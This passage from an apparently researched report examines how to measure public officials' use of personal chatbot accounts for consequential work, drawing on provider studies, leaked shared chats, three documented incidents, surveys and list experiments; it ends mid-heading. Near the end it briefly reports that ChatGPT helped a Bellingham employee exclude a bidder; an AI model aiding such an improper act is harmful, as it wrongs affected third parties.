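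OpenAI can already establish the first for people with government email addresses. *How People Use ChatGPT* also linked accounts to occupation data through the outside vendor mentioned earlier. The vendor returned results only for groups of 100 or more users, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. That threshold would hide a town's youth care team but not a national total for public administration.

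Approval is harder to establish, because it depends on rules that only the employer knows. OpenAI knows which agencies have bought its products, but not which managers tolerate free accounts or which ministries allow them for published text. It could still compare agencies with and without a contract. If staff with government addresses used personal accounts just as much after their agency bought ChatGPT, that would be good evidence that buying an approved tool does not end unsanctioned use.

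To answer the third question, a provider could instruct its classifier to look for consequential work. The main difficulty is testing the classifier. OpenAI checked the labels in its 2025 paper against people's judgements of messages from WildChat, a public collection of chats. WildChat probably contains little government casework, but the chat histories released by Everett and Bellingham consist largely of it. Two people could label a sample of these histories, and the provider could measure how many of the consequential conversations its classifier catches and how many others it flags by mistake. Redactions would make the test easier or harder in places, depending on what the records officers removed.

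Asking users directly may be a better approach. Anthropic linked its survey answers to a random selection of up to 20 sessions per person. It could also ask respondents whether they work for a public body and whether their employer has approved the account. A classifier would then only have to judge the content of the sessions. The sample would still be skewed. About 30 percent of current respondents work in computing or mathematics, only 12 percent are women, and people with fewer than five sessions are left out. Officials who are breaking a rule might also refuse to take part. But the survey would combine officials' answers about permission with records of what they typed, which no existing source does.

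Anthropic has already studied one profession this way. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a November study of scientific researchers that combined a survey with 207,049 Claude sessions. A similar study of public servants would be harder because many government tasks look like ordinary office work, but it would not need a new kind of data.

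### Whether they should count officials at all

The best reason for providers to measure official use is that nobody else can do it on the same scale. The public also has a stronger claim to know about this work than about people's private chats, because public servants do it on the public's behalf. A national figure, broken down by type of work, would not name anyone.

But to produce that figure, a company would have to link personal accounts to employers. The same account may contain messages about an illness, a divorce or a grievance against the department. Once the company records that an account belongs to an official, others can demand that record. OpenAI disclosed the content of 84 accounts, and other data on 307 accounts, in response to requests from governments and law enforcement between July and December 2025. These numbers are tiny for a service of its size. But a public servant's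 employer is part of a government, and it might want to know who broke its chatbot rules or asked a chatbot for help with a complaint to a journalist.

This objection is much weaker for accounts with a government email address, because OpenAI has already sorted those by industry and their owners chose to identify themselves with their employer. Publishing the number of these accounts and the share of their messages that concern consequential work would intrude little further, as long as the groups are large. For people who signed up with a private address, the company would have to infer a government job from their chats or buy outside data on them. That is much more intrusive, and a voluntary survey would be a better way to learn about this group. A count limited to government addresses would be too low, and it could become less accurate if officials heard about it and switched to private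 ones.

The companies also have a commercial interest in the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) announced that US federal, state, local and tribal governments could have ChatGPT without the usual licence fee of $15 per user per month, and with usage at half price. More than a million government employees already had access through earlier agreements. Evidence that officials use personal accounts can help OpenAI sell agencies a protected version. Evidence that they paste children's files into those accounts could also help sales, or it could lead an agency to block ChatGPT, as Victoria's child protection department had to. OpenAI published its count of 18 million government messages in a product announcement, without reporting how many contained confidential material.

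Outsiders cannot fill the gap with the data now available. Anyone may download and reuse the Signals figures, but they are percentages in categories that OpenAI chose, with no breakdown by employer. Researchers cannot apply a different definition of consequential work or check how the classifier labelled a particular message. A statistics agency or privacy regulator could partly solve this by submitting its own questions through a vendor like the one used for the 2025 paper. It would decide what to count but would still depend on the company for the sample and the classifier.

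## Leaked chats and chance discoveries

Outsiders have read large numbers of real chats without a provider's help, mostly because users published them by mistake. In the summer of 2025, people noticed that Google was listing thousands of conversations that users had probably thought were private. Individual cases of official use have also become public by chance, through security alerts, a lawsuit and officials who talked to a reporter.

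### How private chats became searchable

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok (from Elon Musk's company xAI) all have a share button that copies a conversation to a web page with its own address. The user can send the address to a colleague or friend, and anyone who has it can open the page. A search engine can also list the page if its software finds the address and the page doesn't block indexing.

ChatGPT users had to tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" before their chats could appear in Google's results. Many misunderstood the box or ticked it by accident, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore*. Fast Company found almost 4,500 of these chats on Google, and OpenAI then dropped the option. Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI said the risk of accidental oversharing outweighed the benefits.

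The first count was far too low. A researcher later collected nearly 100,000 chats, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. More than 100,000 could still be found after OpenAI had tried to erase them, according to The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025). Removing a page from Google's results does not delete copies held elsewhere, and the Internet Archive had saved copies of many of the chats. The two totals probably cover largely the same conversations, so adding them would count most of them twice.

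In August 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* that search engines had also indexed more than 370,000 Grok chats. In July 2026, Reddit users found a search phrase that brought up a long list of shared Claude chats, some containing work notes. Nolan (2026), in *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot*, reported Anthropic's reply that it gives search engines no directory of shared chats and that nobody can guess the links. The chats soon disappeared from Google's results, but many of the pages stayed online for anyone with the address.

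These collections are much larger than the records released in Washington State, but they cover only a tiny fraction of total use. If a shared ChatGPT conversation contains ten prompts on average, 100,000 conversations contain a million prompts, about as many as ChatGPT received every half minute in mid-2025.

### What analysts counted

The most careful published analysis is *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026). They collected shared conversations from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini in August 2025, removed the chatbots' replies, and replaced obvious identifiers such as phone numbers with placeholders. A language model then searched the remaining text of 100,342 conversations for private information. It found a privacy risk in 8,131 of them, or 8 percent, mostly because users had disclosed identifiers or locations. The system was 77.5 percent accurate when tested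 against expert annotators, so the 8 percent is approximate.

None of the model's 44 codes for private information covers official work. The code "GOVT" refers to government-issued numbers, such as those on passports. Another code covers legal case numbers, but a court clerk, a defence lawyer or a defendant could have typed one.

The review site SafetyDetectives put nearly 60 percent of the exposed ChatGPT conversations it flagged under "professional consultations", according to Information Security Buzz. The examples are of people treating ChatGPT as their therapist or lawyer, so the percentage is easy to misread as a measure of professionals using it for work. The figure also leaves out the conversations that the site did not flag.

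Aharon examined 13,455 public conversations for the security company Knostic in *99% of Publicly Shared AI Chats are Safe, New Study Finds*, and found that people mainly used chatbots to learn. About 99 percent contained no policy violation. This is compatible with the 8 percent in *Chatbot Confessions*, because someone who types in a home address takes a privacy risk without breaking any policy.

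The Washington Post downloaded 93,268 archived ChatGPT conversations and analysed the 47,000 that were in English and dated from June 2024 or later. People sorted a random 500 of these by topic, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points, according to notes on the method by the blogger aritang. A sample of that size is precise enough for common topics but not for rare ones. Even if the people sorting the chats had found no official casework among the 500, the full 47,000 could still have included up to about 280 such chats (0.6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level).

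No analyst appears to have published a count of chats by public servants. 404 Media found discussions of confidential contracts and what looked like non-disclosure agreements, but private companies have those too. The indexed chats did not explicitly identify users, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is removing ChatGPT conversations from Google*, although details in some of them could. A user's job is therefore usually a guess.

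### Who shares a chat

Someone could still search the archived chats for official work, using a definition of their own, which OpenAI's published percentages do not allow. The result would apply only to chats that people chose to share. Let x be the share of all chats that contain consequential official work, s the chance that such a chat becomes public, and r the chance that any other chat does. Then:

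share among public chats = x × s / (x × s + (1 − x) × r)

Suppose officials' casework makes up 1 percent of all chats. If it is a tenth as likely as other chats to become public, it makes up 0.1 percent of the public collection. If it is three times as likely, because colleagues send each other drafts, it makes up 2.9 percent.

Public chats probably overrepresent tolerated use relative to concealed use. An official who is hiding a personal account has little reason to send a colleague a link to a chat, whereas someone in a team that openly uses ChatGPT may do so every week.

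Part of this bias is measurable. The Post also had AI models classify 2,000 of the chats, using methods OpenAI described in its studies. Comparing those labels with OpenAI's results for ordinary accounts would show which topics people share more or less often, but not how officials differ from other users, because neither set of labels identifies officials.

Using this material also raises an ethical problem. Many of the people who wrote these chats did not mean to publish them, and a search for official casework would single out chats about children, patients and benefit claimants who had no say in the matter. Publishing only totals, as *Chatbot Confessions* does, limits the harm, but a person or a program still has to read the text.

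### The acting head of CISA

On 27 January 2026, Politico reported that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA helps defend US government networks. The uploads set off automated security alerts, and CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reviewed whether they had exposed federal information. Politico's sources were four DHS officials, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*.

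CISA confirmed part of this. Its public affairs director, Marci McCarthy, told the trade publication MeriTalk that Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". Hansen reported in MeriTalk that DHS barred most employees from using ChatGPT at the time and that CISA blocked it by default. McCarthy did not say in that statement what Gottumukkala had uploaded, so the description of the documents as sensitive but not classified still depends on the unnamed officials.

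The dates do not match either. Gottumukkala reportedly last used ChatGPT in mid-July, but Politico reported alerts as late as the first week of August. The alerts may have come weeks after the uploads, or one of the two accounts may be wrong.

If CISA's account is right, the best-known case of "shadow AI" in government was probably sanctioned. Gottumukkala could have answered "no" in good faith to a survey question about using unapproved tools. Yet the department's own systems raised alarms about something it had allowed. The exception may have covered the tool but not these documents, or it may have covered both and nobody had adjusted the alerts. Either way, the people who approved the use and the people who monitored it had different ideas of what was allowed. Permission to use the tool did not settle what he could upload, and the controls that came with that permission detected the uploads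 but did not prevent them.

Senator Grassley (2026), who had earlier questioned the two federal judges, wrote to Gottumukkala on 5 February asking for the records behind the approval, any guidance on its scope, a list of the uploads and the findings of the internal review. These documents would show whether the uploads went beyond what DHS had permitted. Later that month DHS moved Gottumukkala to a post at its headquarters. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported wider doubts about Gottumukkala's fitness for the job, and a senior DHS official praised the acting director's work, so the move was not an official finding about ChatGPT.

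Those doubts may help explain why anyone heard about the uploads. The same alert about a junior contracting officer would probably have ended in a private warning, because reporters would have had little interest in it. News stories therefore overrepresent senior people. The CISA case shows that an agency head can make such uploads, but not that agency heads make them more often than their staff.

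### Flood victims' data in New South Wales

After severe floods, the Australian state of New South Wales set up the Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program, which let homeowners apply to have their houses bought, strengthened or moved. Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a contractor for the NSW Reconstruction Authority, which runs the program, uploaded a spreadsheet of applicants' data to ChatGPT. The authority had not authorised the tool, according to its first public notice, *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach*.

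Kristie Clarke, one of the authority's executive directors, later described the discovery to a parliamentary hearing, according to *New details emerge on RA data breach* (Butcher, 2026). The contractor had downloaded the file from the program's database and put it into a personal ChatGPT account, against government IT policy. The authority's IT monitoring detected the file, but to find out exactly what it contained, staff had to ask the contractor for it, and the contractor at first supplied the wrong files.

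The responsible minister, Janelle Saffin, said she was formally notified on 7 July. The public learned of the upload on 6 October, nearly seven months after it happened, when Saffin's *Northern Rivers Resilient Homes Program data breach* (2025) announced an expert review. The authority blamed the delay on having to establish whose data was in the file. Until October, any count of publicly known incidents would have missed this case, even though the agency's own systems had already detected it.

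The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows. The NSW Reconstruction Authority first estimated that up to 3,000 people might be affected, then settled on 2,031, according to its *Resilient Homes Program data breach*. Their data included names, dates of birth and some health information. Yet the incident might add only one to a count of tasks, because the contractor may have wanted only one thing done with the file.

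None of the official accounts explains what the task was. It could have been as consequential as sorting applicants by how urgently they needed help, or as minor as correcting the format of their phone numbers. Whether the use was unsanctioned is clearer here than in the other recent incidents, but whether the task fed into a decision is still unknown. The purpose was probably in the prompt, as in the Eindhoven uploads.

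The case also shows why N, the number of staff, may be too low. In its notices, the authority called the person a contractor, a temporary employee and a temporary staff member. A payroll figure or staff survey may leave out such people, even though they can open the same files as permanent employees.

The NSW Reconstruction Authority has since limited manual downloads from its core systems and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. It has found no sign that anyone else obtained the data, but its statutory register of breaches, updated in March 2026, lists the period for which the information was available as "Ongoing".

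### A report drafted on camera

In the autumn of 2025, protesters, clergy and journalists in Chicago sued over the force federal agents used against them during an immigration operation. Judge Sara Ellis restricted the use of force and explained why in a 223-page opinion that November. Fortune (2025) reported that a two-sentence footnote in the opinion mentions ChatGPT.

Body camera video had captured an agent giving ChatGPT a brief sentence about an encounter and several images and asking it to write a narrative for a report. In passages quoted by WTTW News, Ellis wrote that "to the extent that agents use ChatGPT" for such reports, this further undermined their credibility and might explain inaccuracies in them. The footnote describes one recording and leaves open how many agents did this. Some news reports were less precise and referred to agents in general using AI for their reports. Fox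 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago* referred to "at least one" agent and identified the agency as Customs and Border Protection.

Reports like this help others decide whether the use of force was justified. The agent's method was riskier than asking for a summary, which can be checked against the source document. A use-of-force report is valuable because it records what the agent saw and did, and any details a chatbot adds to one sentence and a few pictures are guesses. The footnote does not establish that the agent filed the text unchanged or that ChatGPT caused any particular error. Ellis found the reports inaccurate by comparing them with the videos, and agents can make such errors without a chatbot.

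The quoted passages do not show whose account the agent used or whether anyone had approved it. Customs and Border Protection is part of DHS, which had barred most employees from ChatGPT that summer. If the ban still applied in the autumn and the agent had no exception, the use was unsanctioned.

This discovery needed more luck than the others. The agent had to open ChatGPT while wearing a running camera, the footage had to become evidence in a lawsuit, and someone had to notice a few moments that had nothing to do with force. *Federal agents engaged in widespread misrepresentations to justify use of force* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plaintiffs' law firm gave the videos to the press after the judge ordered their release. Agents who write their reports at a desk with the camera off leave no such footage.

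### How much one discovery proves

| | What first revealed the use | How the public learned of it | Had the employer approved it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's acting director | Automated security alerts | Officials talked to Politico | Yes, according to CISA |
| New South Wales contractor | IT monitoring | The government announced it | No |
| Immigration agent | Body camera video | A judge's footnote | Unknown |

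A single confirmed case is enough to disprove a claim that something never happens. The New South Wales case shows that a written IT policy does not always keep applicants' files out of personal accounts, and the CISA case shows that more senior staff, not only junior ones, put sensitive documents into public chatbots.

A single public case of a worker putting confidential files into a chatbot is very weak evidence of how common this is, because at least one case would probably surface even if it were extremely rare. Suppose that only one in 100,000 of the 23 million public-sector workers in the United States, or 230 people, did it in a given year, and that each had a 1 percent chance of public exposure. The chance that at least one case would become public is 90 percent (1 − 0.99²³⁰). If one worker in ten did it, the chance would be practically 100 percent. A public case is therefore almost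 as likely in the first situation as in the second, which involves 10,000 times as many people.

The chance of exposure varies with the kind of use and the employer, which makes the number of cases less informative. A spreadsheet of 12,000 rows is more likely to trigger an alert than a pasted paragraph, so large uploads are probably overrepresented among known incidents. Agencies that monitor their traffic, as Eindhoven did, will also find more cases than those that don't.

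An incident can still lead to a measurement if someone then searches a whole group in the same way. The Reconstruction Authority could check its monitoring records for every upload to a chatbot in March 2025, by both contractors and permanent staff. Researchers could run a text detector on all the use-of-force reports from the immigration operation, mixing in reports from before ChatGPT's release to measure false alarms. The report that the agent began on camera, if it was filed, would be a good test of whether the detector catches machine-written text that an agent may have edited.

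## Can the measurements be combined into an estimate?

Nobody appears to have used several of these methods on the same agency at the same time. Anyone making an overall estimate therefore has to take the number of users from one population and the number of tasks from another, and guess what share is consequential. The table compares the kinds of evidence as measures of officials' unsanctioned use.

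| Evidence | What it counts | Whom it covers | What it misses | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff surveys | People who report using AI or unapproved tools | Respondents, often volunteers or paid panel members | Concealed and forgotten use | Too high if the question includes approved AI, too low if it asks about breaking rules |
| Web logs | People who opened a chatbot's site | Staff on office equipment | Private phones, prompts | Either way |
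| Upload monitoring | Files sent to AI sites | Staff on monitored devices | Pasted text, the purpose of the upload | Too low for material shared, too high for confidential files |
| Released chat histories | Conversations | Staff who kept and handed over their chats | Deleted, withheld and redacted chats | Unknown |
| Expert file review | Files that look machine-written | The unit under review | Well-edited text | Either way |
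| Invented citations | Errors that somebody noticed | Mostly people in court cases | Use without visible errors, the type of account | Far too low for chatbot use |
| Text detectors | Machine-written text | Authors of public documents | Research, summaries, edited drafts | Too low for chatbot use, but includes approved tools |
| Providers' studies | Messages or conversations by topic | Users of one company's chatbot | Employer, approval | Cannot isolate officials |
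| Leaked shared chats | Conversations that became public | People who used a share button | Nearly all private chats | Unknown |
| Chance discoveries | Single incidents | People who were caught | Nearly everything else | Far too low |

Averaging these sources would not cancel out their errors. A survey that includes approved tools may overestimate unsanctioned use, and a log that misses private phones may underestimate it, but nobody knows by how much. The sources also count different things, such as people, files and messages.

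### An agency of 10,000 staff

An imagined agency shows how far the available figures can go. The formula is again C = N × p × t × c, with these values:

- **N, the number of staff, is 10,000.** This number is invented.
- **p, the share who use unsanctioned accounts, is 13, 24 or 27 percent.** The Victorian logs of 2023 recorded visits to ChatGPT by about 13 percent of staff. In KPMG's Canadian survey, 24 percent used only public AI tools for work. Butler gives 27 percent for government professionals who report using unsanctioned tools. Applying any of these figures to the whole agency is an assumption.
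- **t, the number of tasks per user, is 20 a month.** This assumes about one task per working day.
- **c, the consequential share of those tasks, is 1, 5 or 20 percent.** These are guesses with no measurement behind them.

| Consequential tasks per month | c = 1% | c = 5% | c = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 users (Victorian logs) | 260 | 1,300 | 5,200 |
| 2,400 users (KPMG) | 480 | 2,400 | 9,600 |
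| 2,700 users (Butler) | 540 | 2,700 | 10,800 |

The highest result is about forty times the lowest. The user counts contribute a factor of about two, and the consequential share contributes a factor of twenty. Even if the agency learned exactly how many unsanctioned users it had, a twentyfold range would remain. Even a rough measurement of what officials use chatbots for would therefore improve the estimate much more than another survey of how many use them.

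The true figure could also fall outside the table's range. Adding the people in KPMG's survey who used both public and employer-provided tools gives about 3,200 users. KPMG's figures on frequency suggest eight or nine occasions a month, not 20. Including these values widens the range to between about 110 and 12,800 tasks, with the highest estimate more than 100 times the lowest.

An average for t also hides how unevenly people use chatbots. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (2026) found in a survey of nearly 10,000 German employees that 64 percent used AI tools but only 20 percent used them frequently. Among the paid survey-takers in Sehgal and colleagues' study, 5 percent accounted for 64 percent of the submissions completed with ChatGPT's help. If use in the imagined agency were equally concentrated, 120 of its 2,400 users would do about 31,000 of the 48,000 monthly tasks. The others would average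 fewer than eight each, so a survey that missed those 120 people would put t at less than half its true value. The consequential share would also depend heavily on whether the 120 worked in child protection or in communications.

To turn these counts into a share of all consequential work, the agency would also need to know how many consequential tasks its staff carry out. If the total were 200,000 a month, another invented figure, the counts in the table would be between 0.13 and 5.4 percent of it.

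### Why a site visit and a survey answer differ

An agency with 2,000 unsanctioned users could produce both the 1,300 visitors in the log and the 2,400 users in the survey, so the two figures are not necessarily a low and a high estimate of the same quantity. If half of the 2,000 open ChatGPT on office equipment and another 300 employees visit the site out of curiosity, the log shows 1,300 people. If 1,600 of the 2,000 admit their use in a survey and 800 colleagues with permission to use a public tool also answer yes, the survey shows 2,400.

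The true number may not lie between the log's 1,300 and the survey's 2,400. If there were 4,000 unsanctioned users, the log would show 1,300 with about a third of them using chatbots on office equipment. The survey would show 2,400 if half of them admitted their use and 400 colleagues who had permission also answered yes.

Someone may message a chatbot during work without using it for the work. Sehgal and colleagues compared the times of workers' ChatGPT messages with the times when those workers were completing paid studies. They found messages during 12,564 submissions, but ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in only 7,100 of these, or 57 percent. An employer cannot tell from a log of site visits which visits contributed to the work.

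### How well people remember their own use

In *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined 66 comparisons of people's self-reported phone and social media use with logs of that use. The correlation between the two was 0.38, so differences in self-reports account for only about 14 percent (0.38²) of the variation in logged use.

In 49 comparisons of average use, the self-reported average was within 5 percent of the logged one in only three, too high in 23 and too low in 23. No standard correction would therefore turn an official's "about twice a week" into a reliable number of tasks. Some logs record background activity as use, but Parry and colleagues consider logs less biased than memory.

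This matters more for t than for p, because most of the studies concerned the duration or amount of use, which is harder to recall than whether one has used a chatbot at all. Breaking an employer's rules is also riskier to admit than phone use, so people may conceal their chatbot use as well as misremember it.

People also have trouble remembering what they use chatbots for. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), 52 people described their AI use before donating their chat histories for analysis. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent kind of use, and participants tended to underestimate how often they asked a chatbot subjective personal questions. After seeing the analysis, 92 percent agreed that it reflected their use. This suggests that faulty memory caused much of the mismatch, though people may also accept a report because it looks authoritative. The sample was small and did not focus on officials.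 Still, asking staff what share of their chatbot tasks was consequential is unlikely to give a usable value for c.

### A question that does not expose anyone

*Underreporting of AI use*, the paper on the University of Chicago study of students, notes that estimates of AI use from surveys in the same setting differ by up to 40 percentage points. Concealment may explain part of that gap, and a list experiment is designed to remove the reason for concealing use.

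Suppose an agency randomly divides 1,000 staff into two groups of 500. Both groups receive three harmless statements: "I worked from home last week", "I cycled to work yesterday" and "I attended a meeting of more than ten people this month". One group's list also includes "I used a personal chatbot account for casework this month". Each person reports only how many statements are true of them. If the average is 1.40 with three statements and 1.65 with four, the added statement is true of about 25 percent of staff. A caseworker who answers "two" doesn't reveal whether they used a chatbot, because any two of the four statements could be true.

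Someone for whom all four statements are true must either answer "four", which reveals that the sensitive one is true, or lie. The harmless statements should therefore rarely all be true of the same person. Sehgal and colleagues tested theirs in two pilots, and only about 1 percent of the people who saw four statements answered "four".

The protection makes the result less precise. With 500 people in each group and typical variation in the answers, the 25 percent estimate would have a margin of error of about twelve points either way. Asking all 1,000 directly would reduce that to three points, though people might lie. The method isn't much use in an agency with only a few hundred employees.

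List experiments on AI use have given different results. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, found almost three times as much cheating with AI among Vietnamese students as the students admitted directly. Sehgal and colleagues asked 2,500 survey-takers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. Of those asked directly, 11.3 percent said yes, while the list experiment gave an estimate of 14.2 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey-takers probably had less to hide than the students, because cheating is forbidden and AI help with a paid study may be allowed. An official who uses a forbidden chatbot account has a reason to hide it, as the students did. Nobody appears to have published a list experiment on employees' use of unapproved chatbots.

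Sehgal and colleagues' other results suggest that even the 14.2 percent is much too low. About 63 percent of the workers in their survey used ChatGPT at least weekly. Among 408 weekly users who had donated their histories, 68 percent had used it for at least one study. If those donors were typical of weekly users, at least 43 percent of all the workers had used it for a study (0.63 × 0.68). But the donors averaged almost 1,750 submissions each, so a single classification error could cause a non-user to be counted as a user. Many users may have forgotten one question they put to ChatGPT two years earlier. A list experiment can reduce fear of exposure but does not help people remember, so it is better to ask about the past month than about "ever".

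### A study that could measure the consequential share

Measuring c requires the text of officials' chats and a way to obtain it from more than a handful of volunteers. A study could work like this:

1. Researchers outside the agency draw a random sample of everyone with access to its systems, including contractors and temporary staff.
2. The agency commits in writing not to ask for individual chats and not to discipline anyone for what the study finds. The staff union also signs the agreement.
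3. The sampled staff export their histories from every chatbot they use, for a fixed period that ended before they heard about the study. Software on their own computers removes names before they hand over the text.
4. The researchers divide the histories into tasks and identify official work done in unapproved accounts.
5. Two raters independently judge whether each of those tasks is consequential, and a third settles disagreements.

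Collecting the histories is feasible. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained them from 300 people who requested their own data under EU data protection law. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated 202,590 conversations. Both studies recruited through crowdsourcing websites, and their participants had much less to fear from an employer than an official would.

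The raters' agreement needs a stricter test than the percentage of matching answers. If 5 percent of tasks are consequential and two raters each flag 5 percent at random, they will agree on about 90 percent of tasks without having judged anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Sehgal and colleagues compared their AI classifier with a human rater on 100 submissions. The two agreed 88 percent of the time on whether ChatGPT had contributed, for a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Only one person did the rating, so the test does not measure how often two people would agree. Judging whether a task feeds into a decision about someone's rights is probably harder than judging whether ChatGPT supplied an answer.

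Even a small study could narrow the range greatly if its participants were typical. Sehgal and colleagues used histories collected by an earlier project, in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people, or 27 percent, donated theirs. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 officials that included 270 unsanctioned users would yield 72 histories. If each history covered six months at 20 tasks a month, together they would contain 8,640 tasks.

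Tasks from one person tend to resemble each other, so 8,640 tasks provide less information than 8,640 tasks from different people would. With m tasks per person and a similarity of ρ between them, the effective number is the total divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If m is 120 and ρ is 0.2, the 8,640 tasks provide about as much information as 350 independent ones. A measured share of 5 percent would then have a margin of error of just over two percentage points, far narrower than the range of 1 to 20 percent in the worked estimate.

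Selective refusal could easily outweigh that sampling error. If the 198 users who refused did consequential work three times as often as the donors, the true share would be about 12 percent instead of 5. Officials who had pasted in a child's file would have the best reason to refuse. Cautious staff would also know that the agency's promise might not protect the chats from a court order or a public records request.

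Sehgal and colleagues found that people who agreed to link their histories to their work records had sent a median of 1.18 prompts a day, the same as those who did not. This is somewhat reassuring, but everyone in that comparison had already donated a chat history, so it is weak evidence about people who refuse from the start. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated chats with companion bots had used chatbots for longer than non-donors and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman model, which estimates each person's probability of donating and adjusts the results accordingly. The adjustment depends on assumptions about unrecorded reasons for refusing, and for officials the main one may be what their chats contain.

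Deleted and unsaved chats also bias the measurement, as with the Washington records. Asking only for ChatGPT histories would miss chats with other services, and 76.5 percent of Sehgal and colleagues' donors used another AI service more than once a month. If people put sensitive work into the chatbot they use least, or delete it afterwards, the measured share would be too low.

### Are approved tools ending the problem?

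An approved chatbot gives staff less reason to use a personal account, but only measuring the same group at least twice can test whether it ends unsanctioned use. The closest to such a test is data from Netskope, a security company that monitors AI use for its customers. In that data, which according to TechCentral.ie runs from October 2024 to October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78 to 47 percent, and the share with employer-managed accounts rose from 25 to 62 percent.

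Over the same year, however, the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled. An organisation that started with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have had 300 a year later, with 141 on personal accounts. The number of personal-account users would have grown by about 80 percent even as their share fell. This calculation is rough because it applies overall percentages to an average organisation, but the number would have fallen only if total users had grown less than 1.7-fold. Prompts grew sixfold, which means they about doubled per user, so the work going to personal accounts may have grown even faster than the number of people using them.

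Lagonsin (2026), in *Netskope says downstream AI data breaches are surging*, reports that the share stopped falling around March 2026 and then began to edge up. In these newer data, 30 percent of AI users used only personal tools and 14 percent used both personal and approved tools, for a total of 44 percent. The proportion using both had been 4 percent in the earliest data and 9 percent a year later. Many employees apparently add an approved account without giving up their personal one.

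Netskope sells products to control this behaviour, and its customers are not a sample of public agencies. The newer data come from a subset of customers, which may differ from the earlier group. Some of the original decline may also have come from people switching to private phones. The figures still suggest that approved tools reduce the share of AI users on personal accounts, but they don't show that the problem is disappearing.

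The latest figure in a series of surveys by the company CybSafe and the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a US nonprofit, is lower than the earlier ones but not directly comparable with them. The share of workers who had shared sensitive work information with AI without their employer's knowledge was 38 percent in CybSafe (2024) and 43 percent in CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-26* (2025). The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026) gives 32 percent, but as a share of people who use AI at work.

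The countries surveyed also changed. BetaNews' *38 percent of workers share sensitive data without permission* (2024) lists seven for 2024, and only the United States, the United Kingdom and India were also in both later surveys. The 2025 question asked whether people had "ever" shared such information. If the 2026 question did too, people who had stopped sharing would still count, so the figure for a fixed group of people could fall only if some forgot or answered differently. New AI users who had not yet shared anything could also lower the percentage, even if existing users behaved the same. Separate results for the three common countries, with the same wording and base each year, would be a better test.

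There is even less to compare for government. The Gallup series reported by Smart Cities Dive does not separate approved tools from personal accounts. Gallup also asks whether employers have adopted AI, but the results from 2025 cannot be compared with earlier ones because Gallup added a "don't know" option that year, and 23 percent chose it. *People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the UK's Civil Service People Survey first included questions about AI in autumn 2025. Those questions concern time savings and expectations, so repeating them would not show whether civil servants had moved to approved accounts.

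Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* asserts that approved tools do not eliminate shadow AI in government. That is plausible, but the survey it cites measured AI use and how many agencies provide a tool only once. No public body appears to have published the same measure of unsanctioned use from before and after it gave staff an approved chatbot.

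## Which safeguards still apply when an official uses a personal account

Suppose a benefits officer uses a free chatbot account, which nobody at the agency has approved, to draft a letter refusing a claim. The officer pastes in the claimant's file, changes a few words of the draft, then signs and sends it. Several deployment safeguards, or controls meant to make a chatbot's use safe, might protect the claimant.

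| Safeguard | Does it apply to the free account? |
|---|---|
| The model's trained behaviour | Yes |
| The provider's rules and monitoring | Yes, but the provider cannot see whether anyone checked the refusal |
| The contract for a sanctioned tool | No |
| The agency's own controls | Mainly those that cover every refusal, with or without a chatbot |

The chatbot's role depends largely on what the officer had decided before opening it. If the officer had already found that the claimant's savings were over the limit, the chatbot only worded the letter. If the officer relied on it to find grounds for a refusal, it played a large part in the decision, though the prompt could look almost the same in both cases.

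### What the model might do

Developers train chatbots to refuse some requests and to answer others with care. This training is part of the model, so it still applies when an official uses a free account on a personal phone. Free and licensed accounts may behave differently, though, because they can run different models and an agency can add its own instructions to a licensed account.

Writing refusal letters is ordinary office work, and many such letters are correct. A model that declined to write them would hinder officers who had decided properly. A more useful model would point out when the file doesn't support a refusal or the letter lacks information about appeals. But the model has only what the officer pasted, so if a payslip is missing, the model may write a convincing letter based on the wrong income.

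The Bellingham records are a reason for caution, since ChatGPT did not refuse to help exclude a bidder, and the benefits officer's prompt need not contain anything improper. However, the Bellingham exchange involved one employee in early 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Researchers could test this with a hundred invented files, half supporting a refusal and half entitling the claimant to the benefit. They would ask the model for a refusal in every case, then count how often it flagged the unjustified refusals and how often it wrongly flagged the justified ones. Repeating the test in free and licensed accounts would show whether the type of account affects the results.

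### What the providers' rules require

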